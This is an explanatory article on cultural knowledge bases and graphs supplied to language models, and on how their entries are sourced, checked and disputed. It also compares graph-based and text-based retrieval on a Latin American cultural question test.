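# Cultural knowledge bases for steering language models, and who settles their disputed entries

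## What is a cultural knowledge base, and why give one to a language model?

A cultural knowledge base is an organised collection of statements about the customs, norms, objects or values of named groups. An entry might record how guests in a country greet their host, or which dish belongs to which festival. Researchers supply these collections to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that answers fit the people and place concerned. The models learn from enormous amounts of text, and *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) points out that facts about less documented cultures appear too rarely in that text for a model to memorise them reliably. A model that lacks such a fact tends to invent an answer rather than decline to give one.

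The right advice on tipping depends on the country. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) gives the norm for restaurants in the United States as 15 to 20 percent for good service. In Japan a tip is unusual and may offend. In *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a scene in which John, an American, pays for dinner in Tokyo with his friend Kenji. The bill is 8,000 yen and John wants to leave 10,000. When asked to write Kenji's reply, the model had him thank John for a very generous tip. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that tipping is uncommon in Japan and can seem rude, and the model had Kenji tell John that 8,000 yen was enough.

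The added sentence came from GPT-3.5 itself. Nguyen and colleagues built their whole collection by prompting that model for cultural statements, so it could produce the fact when asked about Japan but failed to use it in a scene set there. GPT-3.5 is old, and the researchers picked this pair of replies as an illustration, but newer models show a similar gap. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations in which a user hints at where they live, for example by naming a French shop, and then asks for the temperature in a picture. A French user should get 40 °C and an American 104 °F. The models named the right country about 80 percent of the time with one hint and almost always with two, but they chose the matching unit much less reliably.

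### What an entry contains

Knowledge engineers often write a fact as a triple, which has a subject, a relation and an object. The Japanese norm becomes:

(tipping; is not customary in; Japan)

A knowledge base that links things by named relations in this way is called a knowledge graph. Triples that share a subject or an object form a network. "Japan" also appears in entries about chopsticks and birthdays, so software can move from one entry to the next. Nguyen and colleagues use a looser form with a topic, a group and a free-form sentence, so their version is (tipping; Japan; Not a common practice).

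An ontology is the agreed list of categories and relations that a graph may use. Before anyone can enter the tipping triple, somebody has to decide that tipping is a practice, that Japan is a country, and that "is not customary in" can link a practice to a country. Ontologies vary in strictness. For a graph of Latin American culture, Poulenard and colleagues took eight categories from Wikipedia (music, literature, cinema, folklore, food, dance, painting and crafts) but let their software pick the relations freely from the text. A tipping norm would not clearly fit any of these categories.

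A norm is a shared expectation about what people should do in a kind of situation. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and Sang, 2025) includes in its definition the standards of conduct that meet with social approval or disapproval. Under that definition, "not a common practice" does not quite describe a norm, since plenty of uncommon things bother nobody. The remark that a tip can seem rude adds the disapproval that makes not tipping an expectation.

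Grounding means basing a model's answer on supplied material instead of on its memory alone. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store for relevant passages or triples and adds them to the prompt. For the restaurant scene, the researchers first replaced "John" and "Kenji" with "X" and "Y" so that the names would not skew the search. They then converted the scene into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and compared it with the vectors of all the entries. They added the two closest entries to the prompt if those entries met a minimum similarity.

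However, an entry can be similar to a scene without applying to it. When an Argentine visitor pats a new Korean friend on the back, the same search returned an entry on the polite way to beckon. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) therefore tried an extra step in which the model first checks each retrieved text for relevance and discards those that are irrelevant.

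### What the bare triple leaves out

The triple about tipping omits who is paying, where, and on what occasion. With those conditions restored, the norm might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Place | a restaurant in Tokyo |
| Role | a guest who pays the bill |
| Occasion | dinner with a friend |
| Behaviour | leaving more than the amount due |
| Expectation | unusual, and may give offence |

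The extra fields are needed because changing one condition can cancel a norm. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 155,000 norms, each recorded with the setting, roles and personal attributes it presupposes. Drinking coffee in a café is fine for a customer but not for a barista on shift. Software also cannot simply judge each condition separately, because the combination may have a different norm. Drinking soda while working is usually acceptable, and so is a waiter drinking soda, but a waiter should not drink soda while working.

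A norm can also reverse within one country, depending on people's roles. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) examines taarof, the Iranian system of ritual politeness. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first. A chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone should accept, because refusing could look disrespectful. A triple stating that people in Iran first decline an offered drink would be right for the employee but wrong for the executive.

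Norms also differ in how strict they are. *CultureForest* (2026), a test of whether models can apply norms, stores each norm with a country, a domain, a topic and a rating of whether breaking it is ever acceptable. The paper contrasts the ban on pork in Muslim communities with the use of chopsticks in China, where a fork is sometimes acceptable, such as in a steakhouse. The rating is useful, but three language models produced it, not members of the cultures concerned.

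### Training, instructing and supplying

Developers have three ways to change how a model handles culture. One is to train it further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on taarof, the Iranian etiquette under which a passenger should insist on paying when a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time". Without this training, a model is apt to say thank you and leave. After training on 532 examples, the model's success rate in scenes that call for taarof rose from 37 to 79 percent. However, nobody can look up the rule about taxi drivers in the weights and amend it. Anyone who switches to a different model has to train again, and Poulenard and colleagues note that further training can make a model forget what it knew.

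A developer can also instruct the model in the prompt, for example by naming a country or asking it to answer as someone who lives there. This doesn't change the weights or add cultural facts, so it can only bring out what the model has already learned. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on earlier work that measured cultural alignment, meaning how well a model's answers fit a group's norms or values on a stated test. In that work, models gave answers close to Western value profiles by default, and their answers moved towards a target country's profile when the prompt named the country. The language of the prompt can also have an effect. On the taarof scenes, DeepSeek V3 scored 37 percent when prompted in English and 69 percent in Persian.

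Supplying knowledge means giving the model a fact when it answers, as with the sentence about tipping. Knowledge supplied this way, without changing the weights, is a scaffold. *NormCraft* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows one model answering a request for sunscreen advice with and without a supplied norm; with the norm, it also recommends suitable clothing. The supplied text is part of the prompt, as an instruction would be, but it states the content of the norm, so a person can read it and disagree with it.

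These routes can use the same norms. Wang and colleagues tried both putting one set of norms in the prompt and training the model on it. In *NormCraft*, a second model trained for the job writes a new norm for each request. People can read that norm, but there is no stored entry that someone could correct permanently.

### What explicit entries promise

The argument for a store of written entries is that it gives developers control. Poulenard and colleagues argue that triples are easy to inspect, update and trace back to sources. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a developer who relies on a model's hidden knowledge cannot tell which piece of it the model used, and so cannot steer the model. These are claims about how such systems ought to behave, and each needs testing.

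Whether readers can trace a statement to its source depends on how the knowledge base was built. Poulenard and colleagues extract their triples from Wikipedia articles and keep a link from each triple to its article. This record of where a statement came from is called its provenance. Nguyen and colleagues have a model write the entries, and they acknowledge that this makes statements untraceable. Their tipping entry, for example, is easy to read but has no author or source document.

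Inspection also has limits. In one question, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, with "coffee" and "real madrid" among the choices. The right answer is "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club, but Google's Gemini model chose Real Madrid when it had no help. With some settings of the knowledge base, Gemini answered correctly, although none of the retrieved texts mentioned the club. One of those settings had retrieved only a general text about sport in Ethiopia, which perhaps steered the model away from foreign teams. Reading that text would not have shown why the model chose "coffee".

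Editing an entry helps correct a model only if the model uses the entry. *CultureForest* found that models do better with the relevant norms in the prompt, but that their ability to use those norms still limits their performance.

### How a description becomes a prescription

"Tipping is not common in Japan" describes what people do. In the dinner scene, the model turned it into advice by having Kenji tell John to keep his money. Every norm entry becomes advice once a model acts on it, and the people who write entries do not always distinguish description from advice. In NormBank, the label "expected" covers both behaviour that duty requires and behaviour that is merely very likely. A *CultureForest* entry on business meetings in Afghanistan combines a judgement with a frequency: "Bargaining is an acceptable and common way of negotiating."

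Survey data clearly shows how a majority's view can be treated as a whole country's. Wang and colleagues use the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and score a model by how close it comes to each country's most common answer. About 89 percent of American respondents call family very important, so "very important" becomes the correct answer for an American. One norm that a model derived from the survey is that the majority of Americans believe in life after death. The summary norm built on it omits "the majority" and attributes the belief to Americans in general.

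People don't always follow their own norms. The native Persian speakers whom Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested gave the expected reply in about 82 percent of the scenes that called for taarof. A model that followed a knowledge base's entries every time would be stricter about Iranian manners than these speakers were. Borah and colleagues asked people in five countries about scenes in which a norm conflicts with a personal wish, such as a diner in the United States who would rather round up the bill than tip 15 percent. Participants agreed with one another least about their own culture.

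Models also differ in how strictly they follow an entry. In the same study, a Mistral model almost always chose the norm, even where both people in the scene preferred to ignore it, while a Llama model often followed their preference instead. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a common practice as an obligation, and want users to be able to contest a norm or decline advice based on it.

### Contested values and contested edges

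Some disagreements are about the value in an entry. Ziems and colleagues found that their annotators disagreed over whether honouring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians at the Cambodian New Year. One annotator, who probably knew the Cambodian tradition of Pithi Srang Preah, marked it as normal, while another, who did not know the tradition, marked it as unexpected. A little research would settle that disagreement. A disputed fact in the full sense is a statement on which informed parties give different values. For example, Russia and Ukraine give different answers on which country Crimea belongs to, and research would not settle the matter because neither lacks information.

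Sometimes the only problem is that an entry can hold one value when people use two. Miao and colleagues, for example, left the United Kingdom out of their questions on distance and room size because people there mix metric and imperial units.

Other disputes are about a category boundary, or what counts as a member of a category. To remove duplicates, Nguyen and colleagues had software merge "Japan", "Japanese" and "Japanese culture" into one group. This causes no problem for dinner in Tokyo, but two people who agree about tipping there can still disagree about whether the tipping entry covers a Japanese restaurant in Chicago. Redefining "Japanese" changes what every entry filed under it covers, whereas correcting a value changes only one entry.

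The same merging step also determined whether the tipping entry would mention rudeness. Five of the nine generated statements behind the entry described tipping only as uncommon, and the other four added that it may seem rude. GPT-3.5 kept the rudeness in its summary sentence, which the researchers gave the model before it wrote Kenji's second reply.

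## Where do the entries come from, and whose lives do they describe?

GPT-3.5 both generated and summarised the tipping entry, and nobody from Japan helped write it. Researchers have also filled cultural knowledge bases in other ways. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 320 papers that introduce cultural datasets. Some teams recruit people to write or label material, some adapt existing text such as social media posts or Wikipedia, some start from social science such as value surveys, and some have a language model generate the material. Most combine these methods. Teams that want structured cultural knowledge tend to rely on models, because such knowledge is hard to extract directly from raw text.

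An entry's source determines who gets to describe a group. An entry about Japan may come from a travel site, a surprised visitor, a Wikipedia editor or a pattern in a model's training data, and the finished sentence can look the same in each case.

### Web pages, comments and encyclopedia articles

The main methods date from 2023 and 2024, and the first used text that people had already written. In *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) ran a system called CANDLE over a cleaned crawl of 365 million English web pages. A year later, members of the same group produced the collection with the tipping entry.

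CANDLE collected entries on food in 196 countries, starting with about 8 billion sentences and keeping the 300 million that mentioned a country or its people. Grammar rules then removed personal and one-off statements, such as "I visited Germany to eat currywurst", but were meant to keep generalisations such as "Germans like their currywurst". That left 13 million sentences, of which a language model classified 769,000 as being about food. Clustering software grouped sentences with the same meaning into 42,000 clusters, and GPT-3 wrote a summary sentence for each. The system also extracted recurring terms, such as "miso soup". It then ranked the clusters, favouring statements that were frequent and that set one country apart from others, and discarded leftovers such as restaurant advertisements. About 8,800 clusters remained.

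Across all topics, CANDLE produced 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters. Each entry has a group, a facet of life such as clothing, and a sentence, for example that the Chinese wear white at funerals because they associate it with mourning. The 386 groups include 100 occupations, so lawyers and firefighters have entries alongside Germans and Buddhists. Because every source page was in English, the entries on many countries probably draw heavily on writing by outsiders, or by locals for foreigners.

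Collections of this kind tend to state a custom flatly, as if everyone in the country followed it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *CultureBank* to record disagreement as well. They collected 720,000 English comments from TikTok posts with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". A small classifier picked out about 400,000 that concerned culture, and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, sorted the content of each into fields such as the group, the setting, the person acting and the behaviour. Software then clustered similar comments and dropped clusters with fewer than five comments, and another model summarised the rest. After moderation, the TikTok collection had about 12,000 entries. A second run on Reddit added about 11,000.

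The last of each entry's eleven fields is an agreement level, the share of comments in the cluster that agree with the statement. According to the entry on Australia, tipping is not common or expected. Its agreement level is 0.5, which shows that commenters were divided. The entry does not show what the minority thought, because the summarising model was instructed to include only the dominant opinion when comments conflicted. The agreement level also depends on how the comments were clustered. The clusters scored 0.14 on a measure of separation that runs from -1 to 1, which means that many comments were almost as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own.

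People often post about culture shock because something has surprised them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may therefore exaggerate striking differences and underrepresent ordinary life. Some entries describe people from one culture encountering another, such as the one on Americans in France confused by electricity bills and driving habits.

Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *No Culture Left Behind*, built their collection, CultureAtlas, from Wikipedia, arguing that public editing removes controversies until editors reach common ground. They downloaded pages on topics such as holidays and dining etiquette for every country and followed links up to two steps away. They added each page's version in the country's main language, translated into English. The 41,000 pages contained 907,000 sentences. A language model discarded those about single events, which left 127,000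 general statements, and the researchers had each one rewritten to make sense on its own.

For the 21,000 statements most relevant to breaking norms, a model also filled in a profile listing country, region, ethnic group, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation. The profile can limit an entry to part of a country. In southern China, for example, married people give red envelopes at New Year to the unmarried, most of whom are children. CultureAtlas covers 193 countries and 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups.

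### Asking a model instead

In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues built a collection called MANGO by generating entries with GPT-3.5 instead of extracting them from existing text. In each prompt, they either named a concept, such as chopsticks, and asked how cultures differ over it, or named a culture, such as Japan, and let the model choose the concepts. Each prompt included five examples from a pool of ten written by people. The researchers took their starting concepts and cultures from older collections, including CANDLE, then ran a second round using new ones from the model's answers. GPT-3.5 produced about 580,000 distinct statements, which the researchers filtered and clustered into 167,000 entries on 11,000 cultures.

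The whole run took less than five hours and cost 112 dollars. Frequency in MANGO measures how often GPT-3.5 repeats a statement, whereas in CANDLE it measures how many web sentences express it, and in CultureBank how many commenters make it. The nine statements behind the tipping entry show that GPT-3.5 gives this answer readily, but they all come from one source and don't show how many Japanese people would agree.

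The model also produced far more entries about some groups than others. MANGO has 9,097 for the United States and 4,597 for Japan, but 101 for Inuit communities and 73 for Maori culture.

### From single facts to chains of actions

A wedding or a breakfast is a sequence of actions, which a list of separate facts does not capture. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, tried to extract such sequences from OpenAI's GPT-4o and store them in a Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph. Each entry is a triple that links two actions by an if-then relation, and triples join into longer paths. The graph has five relation types, in which "x" stands for the person acting and "o" for other people:

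| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xNext | what x will probably want to do next | buys groceries → wants to cook |
| xEffect | what the action does to x | gives a gift → gets thanked |
| xNeed | what x must do first | cooks a meal → gathers ingredients beforehand |
| oNext | what others will probably want to do next | calls the police → others want to send officers |
| oEffect | what the action does to others | insults someone → others feel angry |

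The researchers covered China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt, with 65 subtopics ranging from breakfast to inheritance. They built a graph in English for each country and a second in the local language for every country except England.

In the first stage, GPT-4o receives a country, a subtopic and the five relations, and writes as many triples as it can. In the second, it expands the triples that use xNext or oNext by filling in the steps between the two actions, then adding what might follow the second action. Software compares each new follow-up action with every action already in the graph. If the closest match has a similarity above 0.8, the software uses the existing action; otherwise it adds the new one. This merging joins separate chains that reach the same action. It can also erase a distinction if two actions have similar wording but involve different customs.

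The software carries at most six continuations of an action into the next round, and the researchers ran three rounds. After removing duplicates and malformed triples, they had 37,363 in English and 16,709 in the local languages.

Two native raters per country then judged a sample. Each had lived in the country for at least ten years and had parents from there. They judged whether a triple was correct, whether it was culturally relevant, meaning specific to the country and not common everywhere, and whether a whole path was coherent. The table gives the percentage of positive ratings:

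| Country and language | Culturally relevant | Correct | Coherent path |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| China, English | 80.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 |
| China, Chinese | 59.1 | 85.2 | 59.9 |
| Egypt, English | 56.9 | 89.2 | 96.1 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 13.4 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Japan, English | 72.7 | 88.3 | 42.9 |
| Japan, Japanese | 55.9 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia, English | 40.0 | 81.0 | 72.2 |
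| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.1 | 70.7 | 73.9 |

Egypt has the widest gap, with 56.9 percent relevance in English and 13.4 percent in Arabic. Raters accepted 82.8 percent of the Arabic entries as correct, but most were too general to describe Egypt in particular. Tonga and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had too little training text in the local languages. The form of Arabic may also have contributed, because the researchers used Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians mostly keep for writing and formal occasions, while they speak Egyptian Arabic at home.

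English did better in some other comparisons, but Indonesian entries were slightly more relevant than English ones, and paths about Japan were more coherent in Japanese than in English. The English paths averaged 18 steps and the Japanese ones four, so the English ones had more chances to go wrong.

### Can one model's knowledge correct another?

A collection of cultural entries extracted from GPT-4o to correct another model cannot contain a custom that GPT-4o never learned, and it repeats GPT-4o's mistakes. If a developer gives the entries back to GPT-4o, they add no new information, though they can still prompt it to use a fact it would otherwise have left out, as happened in the restaurant scene. A smaller model may learn something from the entries, but it also picks up the mistakes in them.

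In the CANDLE experiments, Nguyen and colleagues tested the first case directly by having GPT-3 answer 500 multiple-choice questions from online culture quizzes. It got 77.0 percent right without help, 81.4 percent when the prompt included related CANDLE entries, and 75.4 percent when the prompt included statements GPT-3 had generated itself. Many of the generated statements were bland, such as one that people in China wear coats and scarves in winter.

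MANGO had more success with dialogues. When GPT-3.5 wrote conversations between people from different cultures, raters preferred the version with MANGO entries in the prompt 44.7 percent of the time and the version without them 40.7 percent; the rest were ties. In a separate comparison, they preferred replies based on MANGO and CANDLE equally often. The quiz and dialogue results are compatible because reminding a model of facts it has already learned can improve a dialogue without helping it answer quiz questions about facts it lacks.

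Tonga and colleagues tested the second case by giving GPT-4o's triples and paths to 12 models with at most 9 billion parameters. They used two multiple-choice tests written by people, one covering 11 Indonesian provinces and the other 13 Arab countries. The change in average accuracy ranged from -1.5 to +1.2 points, depending on the test, the language and whether the prompt contained triples or a path. Every variant raised the average slightly on the Indonesian test, but seven of the eight variants lowered it on the Arab test.

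Individual models varied widely around these averages. With Arabic triples and English prompts, one version of Qwen 2.5 rose from 49.3 to 59.6 percent on the Arab test, while a version of Llama 3.1 fell from 49.3 to 37.2. Several other models scored close to 33 percent with or without help, the score expected from guessing among three options, so the test shows little about whether the entries were useful to them. The graph also described only one of the 13 countries, Egypt.

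The researchers then had three of the models write five-sentence stories set in Egypt, China or Indonesia. For stories in English, raters' scores for cultural relevance rose for every model and country when the prompt included a path from the graph. Llama's Egyptian stories went from 6.3 to 8.7 out of 10. Results were mixed for stories in the local languages. Llama's Indonesian stories improved from 4.7 to 6.3, but Qwen's Arabic stories scored slightly lower.

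Such entries are easier to use in stories than in multiple-choice tests, because a story about an Egyptian wedding can include whatever custom the path supplies, while a test question may be about a custom the path doesn't mention. The higher ratings show that the entries gave the English stories recognisable local detail, but the test scores give little reason to think the models became more accurate about the places described.

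### What "curated" means

All five teams had people check some of their entries, but the checks differed in size and purpose:

| Collection | Entries | Checked | By whom | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDLE | 60,000 clusters | 100 from five countries, and 500 in a comparison with GPT-3 | crowdworkers | plausible, familiar, distinctive |
| CultureBank | 23,000 | a sample of 200 | four annotators | well formed, traceable online, meaningful |
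| CultureAtlas | 127,000 sentences | 10 per processing step | five judges | correctly labelled true or false |
| MANGO | 167,000 | 300 | 33 crowdworkers, three per entry | cultural relevance, no stereotypes, good English |
| Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph | 54,000 triples | about 2,900 | two natives per country | correct, specific to the country, coherent |

CultureBank's annotators checked whether information related to each entry existed online, not whether the entry was true, because Shi and colleagues thought self-reported experiences were too hard to fact-check. About 93 percent of the TikTok entries passed this check, but a popular myth would also pass it.

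CultureAtlas covers more than 2,500 ethnolinguistic groups, while its judges identified with places and groups in countries such as the United States, China, Korea and India. They passed 49.5 percent of the original Wikipedia sentences and 93.2 percent of the processed ones. Much of that improvement may come from clearer wording, because the guidelines counted an ambiguous pronoun as a fault.

CultureAtlas also contains statements that are meant to be false, for testing models. A language model invented them, GPT-4 removed the absurd ones, and a web search was used to check the rest for evidence that they were true. One of the statements is that people in India commonly mix rice with chutney, but rice with pachadi, a kind of chutney, is everyday food in Andhra Pradesh.

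Among MANGO's raters, 42 percent said they were very familiar with the cultures in their tasks, and 21 percent said they were not familiar. The researchers advised those who were unfamiliar to search the internet, which probably contains much the same material that GPT-3.5 learned from. The raters' agreement on cultural relevance was also low, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Tonga and colleagues had much better qualified raters and checked about 5 percent of their triples. Even so, they advise against using the graph in a product without weighing the risks. Nguyen and colleagues give the same advice about MANGO.

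The samples are small partly because ratings are expensive. MANGO's raters earned 30 cents for every five statements, so three ratings of every entry would have cost about 30,000 dollars, while generating all the entries cost 112 dollars. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had five annotators check each item, but it contains only 1,696 questions.

Later projects can inherit these weaknesses. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) draws candidate questions about values from several datasets, including all 22,990 CultureBank records. Research on what cultures value can therefore include material that people posted because something surprised them.

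### Entries written by the people they describe

For some recent collections, members of a culture supply the content. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, did this for part of a collection called SCALE. They first took the names of dishes, garments, festivals, landmarks and other items for 29 countries from Wikidata, an open database that volunteers edit. Next they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to 300 more items per country and topic. Finally, they asked people in nine countries about food, clothing and festivals. These contributors supplied about 200 items per topic that were missing from the other two sources.

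The researchers chose topics such as cooking and clothing because databases cover them poorly. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90 percent of the data they collected. Cooking and clothing vary by region and change quickly, and much of what people know about them never reaches a database.

The team ranked each list of Gemini's items by popularity in web searches and sent the least popular 30 percent to three annotators from the country. One "yes" was enough to keep an item. The researchers argue that disagreement may reflect regional variation, which is reasonable for a dish known in only one province. But the rule also admits an invented dish if one annotator mistakes it for a real one, and nobody checked the more popular 70 percent.

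A SCALE entry is only a name, such as lavash under Armenian cuisine. It doesn't include when people eat lavash or with whom. For *What's Not on the Plate?*, Gogoi, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected much more context. They paid 338 rural women in eastern and north-eastern India to record 1,060 recipes in ten languages, using a phone app that works offline and requires little reading. Each recipe has local ingredient names, instructions, photographs, spoken explanations and notes on traditional occasions, such as whether people make the dish only during the monsoon or eat it after childbirth. The researchers hope to link the recipes to FKG.in, an Indian food knowledge graph that mostly covers ingredients, processes, nutrition and dish names.

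The women received 750 rupees per recipe, or roughly 9 dollars, while MANGO cost less than a tenth of a cent per entry. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a recipe with photographs and recordings contains far more than one sentence, and the payment excludes the project's coordinators and software. But the gap of around ten thousand to one helps explain why the largest collections come from models.

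Having members check what a model has written would be much cheaper than having them write everything. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* puts the full cost of a participant in Japan, including recruitment and quality control, at about $28.50 an hour. If Japanese raters worked at the speed MANGO's researchers assumed, three of them could each check all 4,597 entries on Japan for about $2,000 in total. They could remove false entries, but they would still have to add whatever GPT-3.5 had left out.

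Entries can also come from unpaid contributors. Volunteers from the communities concerned wrote and annotated *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test for language models. Some of their riddles refer to persecution, dictatorship or slavery, and the project kept most of this material because it is part of how the communities remember events. It removed eight riddles and added content notes to 56. CultureBank instead used automatic filters and manual review to remove controversial content, which risks losing painful subjects that community members would want to include. *CulturalRiddles* credits each riddle to a community, so readers can't see which person wrote it.

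Members also describe only part of their group's life. The contributors to the Indian recipe collection were mainly women aged 15 to 45, recruited by local coordinators. Many dishes depend on plants that people can gather or grow only in certain seasons, so the first round missed a significant number of off-season recipes. Local coordinators and then project managers checked the entries, mainly for completeness and consistency. In the next phase, the researchers plan to expand the questionnaire from 15 questions to more than 100, adding questions on health beliefs, farming and where ingredients come from.

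## Does it help to store cultural facts as a graph rather than as text?

A developer using an encyclopedia article about a dish can store its paragraphs as they are, or extract the facts into a graph of triples and discard the rest. Triples are shorter and easier to correct one at a time, but anything the extraction misses is lost. In September 2026, Poulenard and colleagues compared the two approaches on 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles about Latin American culture. Overall, a small language model answered 60.17 percent of questions correctly without help, 89.71 percent with the best graph method and 93.38 percent with passages from the articles.

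The questions come from LatamQA, a multiple-choice test that Karmim, Pino and colleagues describe in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026). They had a language model write questions, correct answers and wrong options from Wikipedia articles. One question is which Mexican state has the memela, a thick maize cake, as a traditional dish (Puebla). Another is on which day of the month people in Argentina and Uruguay traditionally eat gnocchi (the 29th). Poulenard and colleagues used one question per article, each with four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

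### From articles to triples

To build the graph, the researchers used KGGen, a program that Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *KGGen*, designed to turn any text into triples. They cut the articles into segments of 5,000 characters and gave each one to Mistral Small 3.2, an open model. The model first lists the people, places and things in the segment, then writes triples that link them. The memela article might yield:

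(memela; is a traditional dish of; Puebla)

Software then pools the triples on each topic, and the model merges duplicates. The model proposes a group of names with the same meaning, such as "NYC" and "New York City", then checks the group in a second call. If the group passes, its members get one label. Mo and colleagues also want "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses" to become one entity, but they acknowledge that KGGen sometimes merges too much or too little.

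The finished graph had 336,000 nodes (the subjects and objects of triples) and 135,000 edges (the relations between them). Extraction cost 72 euros.

### Three ways to use the triples

The simplest method, called top-k retrieval, finds the k triples most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt as text. It scores each triple separately and ignores the links between them.

A search of this kind can miss a fact two steps away from the words in the question. *G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) therefore selects a connected piece of the graph by solving the Prize-Collecting Steiner Tree problem. Nodes that resemble the question get a prize, every edge has a cost, and the algorithm looks for the connected piece with the highest total of prizes minus costs.

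Suppose that in a small invented graph, "memela" earns a prize of 3 and "Puebla" earns 2. "Jalisco" is one of the wrong options and earns 1, because the search uses the options as well as the question. Memela links to Cholula, a city that earns nothing, and Cholula links to Puebla. Jalisco is three edges beyond Puebla. With a cost of 0.5 per edge, the totals are:

| Piece of the graph | Prizes | Edges | Prizes minus costs |
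|---|---|---|---|
| memela | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| memela, Cholula | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| memela, Cholula, Puebla | 5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| all of these, plus the path to Jalisco | 6 | 5 | 3.5 |

The algorithm picks memela, Cholula and Puebla. It includes Cholula because that node leads to Puebla, and leaves out Jalisco because the penalty for reaching it is larger than its prize. The full version by He and colleagues also assigns prizes to edges that resemble the question.

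G-Retriever then adds a trained encoding of the selected piece of the graph. A neural network called a graph encoder passes information along the edges and averages the result into a single vector. A second network converts this vector into the form the language model uses for words, though it doesn't correspond to any readable word. The software places the converted vector at the start of the prompt, before the written triples and the question. Training adjusts these two networks so that the language model picks the right answers, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Poulenard and colleagues trained on some of the LatamQA questions and tested on others, rotating the split so that every question was used for testing.

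### Text won on most topics

All the methods supplied knowledge to the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. The text method searched for the five most relevant passages of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Topic | Questions | Unaided | Top-k triples | Trained graph method | Text passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
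| Literature | 1,515 | 60.06 | 71.61 | 89.44 | 93.20 |
| Music | 1,306 | 57.73 | 70.36 | 88.36 | 92.11 |
| Cinema | 1,269 | 59.33 | 73.68 | 88.49 | 90.78 |
| Folklore | 575 | 63.82 | 78.78 | 92.87 | 96.69 |
| Food | 388 | 61.59 | 78.86 | 93.04 | 87.37 |
| Dance | 378 | 63.22 | 73.01 | 93.12 | 96.03 |
| Painting | 277 | 59.56 | 74.36 | 88.81 | 90.97 |
| Crafts | 140 | 65.71 | 77.14 | 86.43 | 94.28 |
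| All | 5,848 | 60.17 | 75.60 | 89.71 | 93.38 |

The trained graph method reduced the error rate from 39.83 to 10.29 percent. This is a 74 percent reduction, as the paper's conclusion states, though its abstract gives 72 percent. Text passages reduced errors by 83 percent. The text method's overall score is slightly higher than its topic scores imply. Weighting the topic scores by the number of questions gives 92.5 percent, which would put the graph 2.8 points behind text instead of 3.7.

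The graph did better than text only on food, with about 361 correct answers out of 388, compared with 339 for text. Poulenard and colleagues suggest that food articles share so much vocabulary that a text search fetches the wrong passages, and that triples remove some of this noise. They didn't test this explanation, and the difference is only 22 questions. On crafts, text did better by 11 questions out of 140.

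Literature, music and cinema make up 70 percent of the questions, so the overall score is a poor measure of knowledge about crafts. This imbalance comes from Spanish Wikipedia, which supplied 1,306 articles on music and 140 on crafts. Poulenard and colleagues attribute the imbalance to what editors choose to write about, and note that Wikipedia underrepresents knowledge that people pass on by speech or through craftwork. Storing the articles as a graph doesn't improve this coverage, because the graph can only contain information from those articles.

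The graph method did use a shorter context, averaging 875 tokens per question against 2,814 for text. A shorter prompt costs less to process, which matters for a service that answers many questions. However, the lengths depend on how many passages or triples the developer supplies. The study didn't compare the methods at equal length, so it doesn't show which is more accurate for a given number of tokens.

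### Extraction loses information

The graph could have trailed because the search picked the wrong triples or because the graph didn't contain the right ones. To find out, the researchers restricted each search to the article that the question came from. The score rose to 96.72 percent for text but only to 90.27 percent for the trained graph method. The restriction hardly helped the graph, which suggests that the extraction had dropped or garbled facts.

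They also built a second graph by giving the extracting model hints from the test questions and their options. This raised the trained graph method to 91.41 percent and top-k triples to 77.92 percent. The researchers treat this graph as a diagnostic because a real developer can't know users' questions in advance. The gains suggest that ordinary extraction leaves out some of what people will ask about. Even with the hints, the graph remained 2 points behind text.

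KGGen also loses facts on its developers' own test. Mo and colleagues took 15 facts from each of 100 short articles and checked whether another model could infer each fact from the relevant part of the graph. The model could infer 66 percent of the facts from KGGen's graphs, compared with 48 and 30 percent for two older extraction programs.
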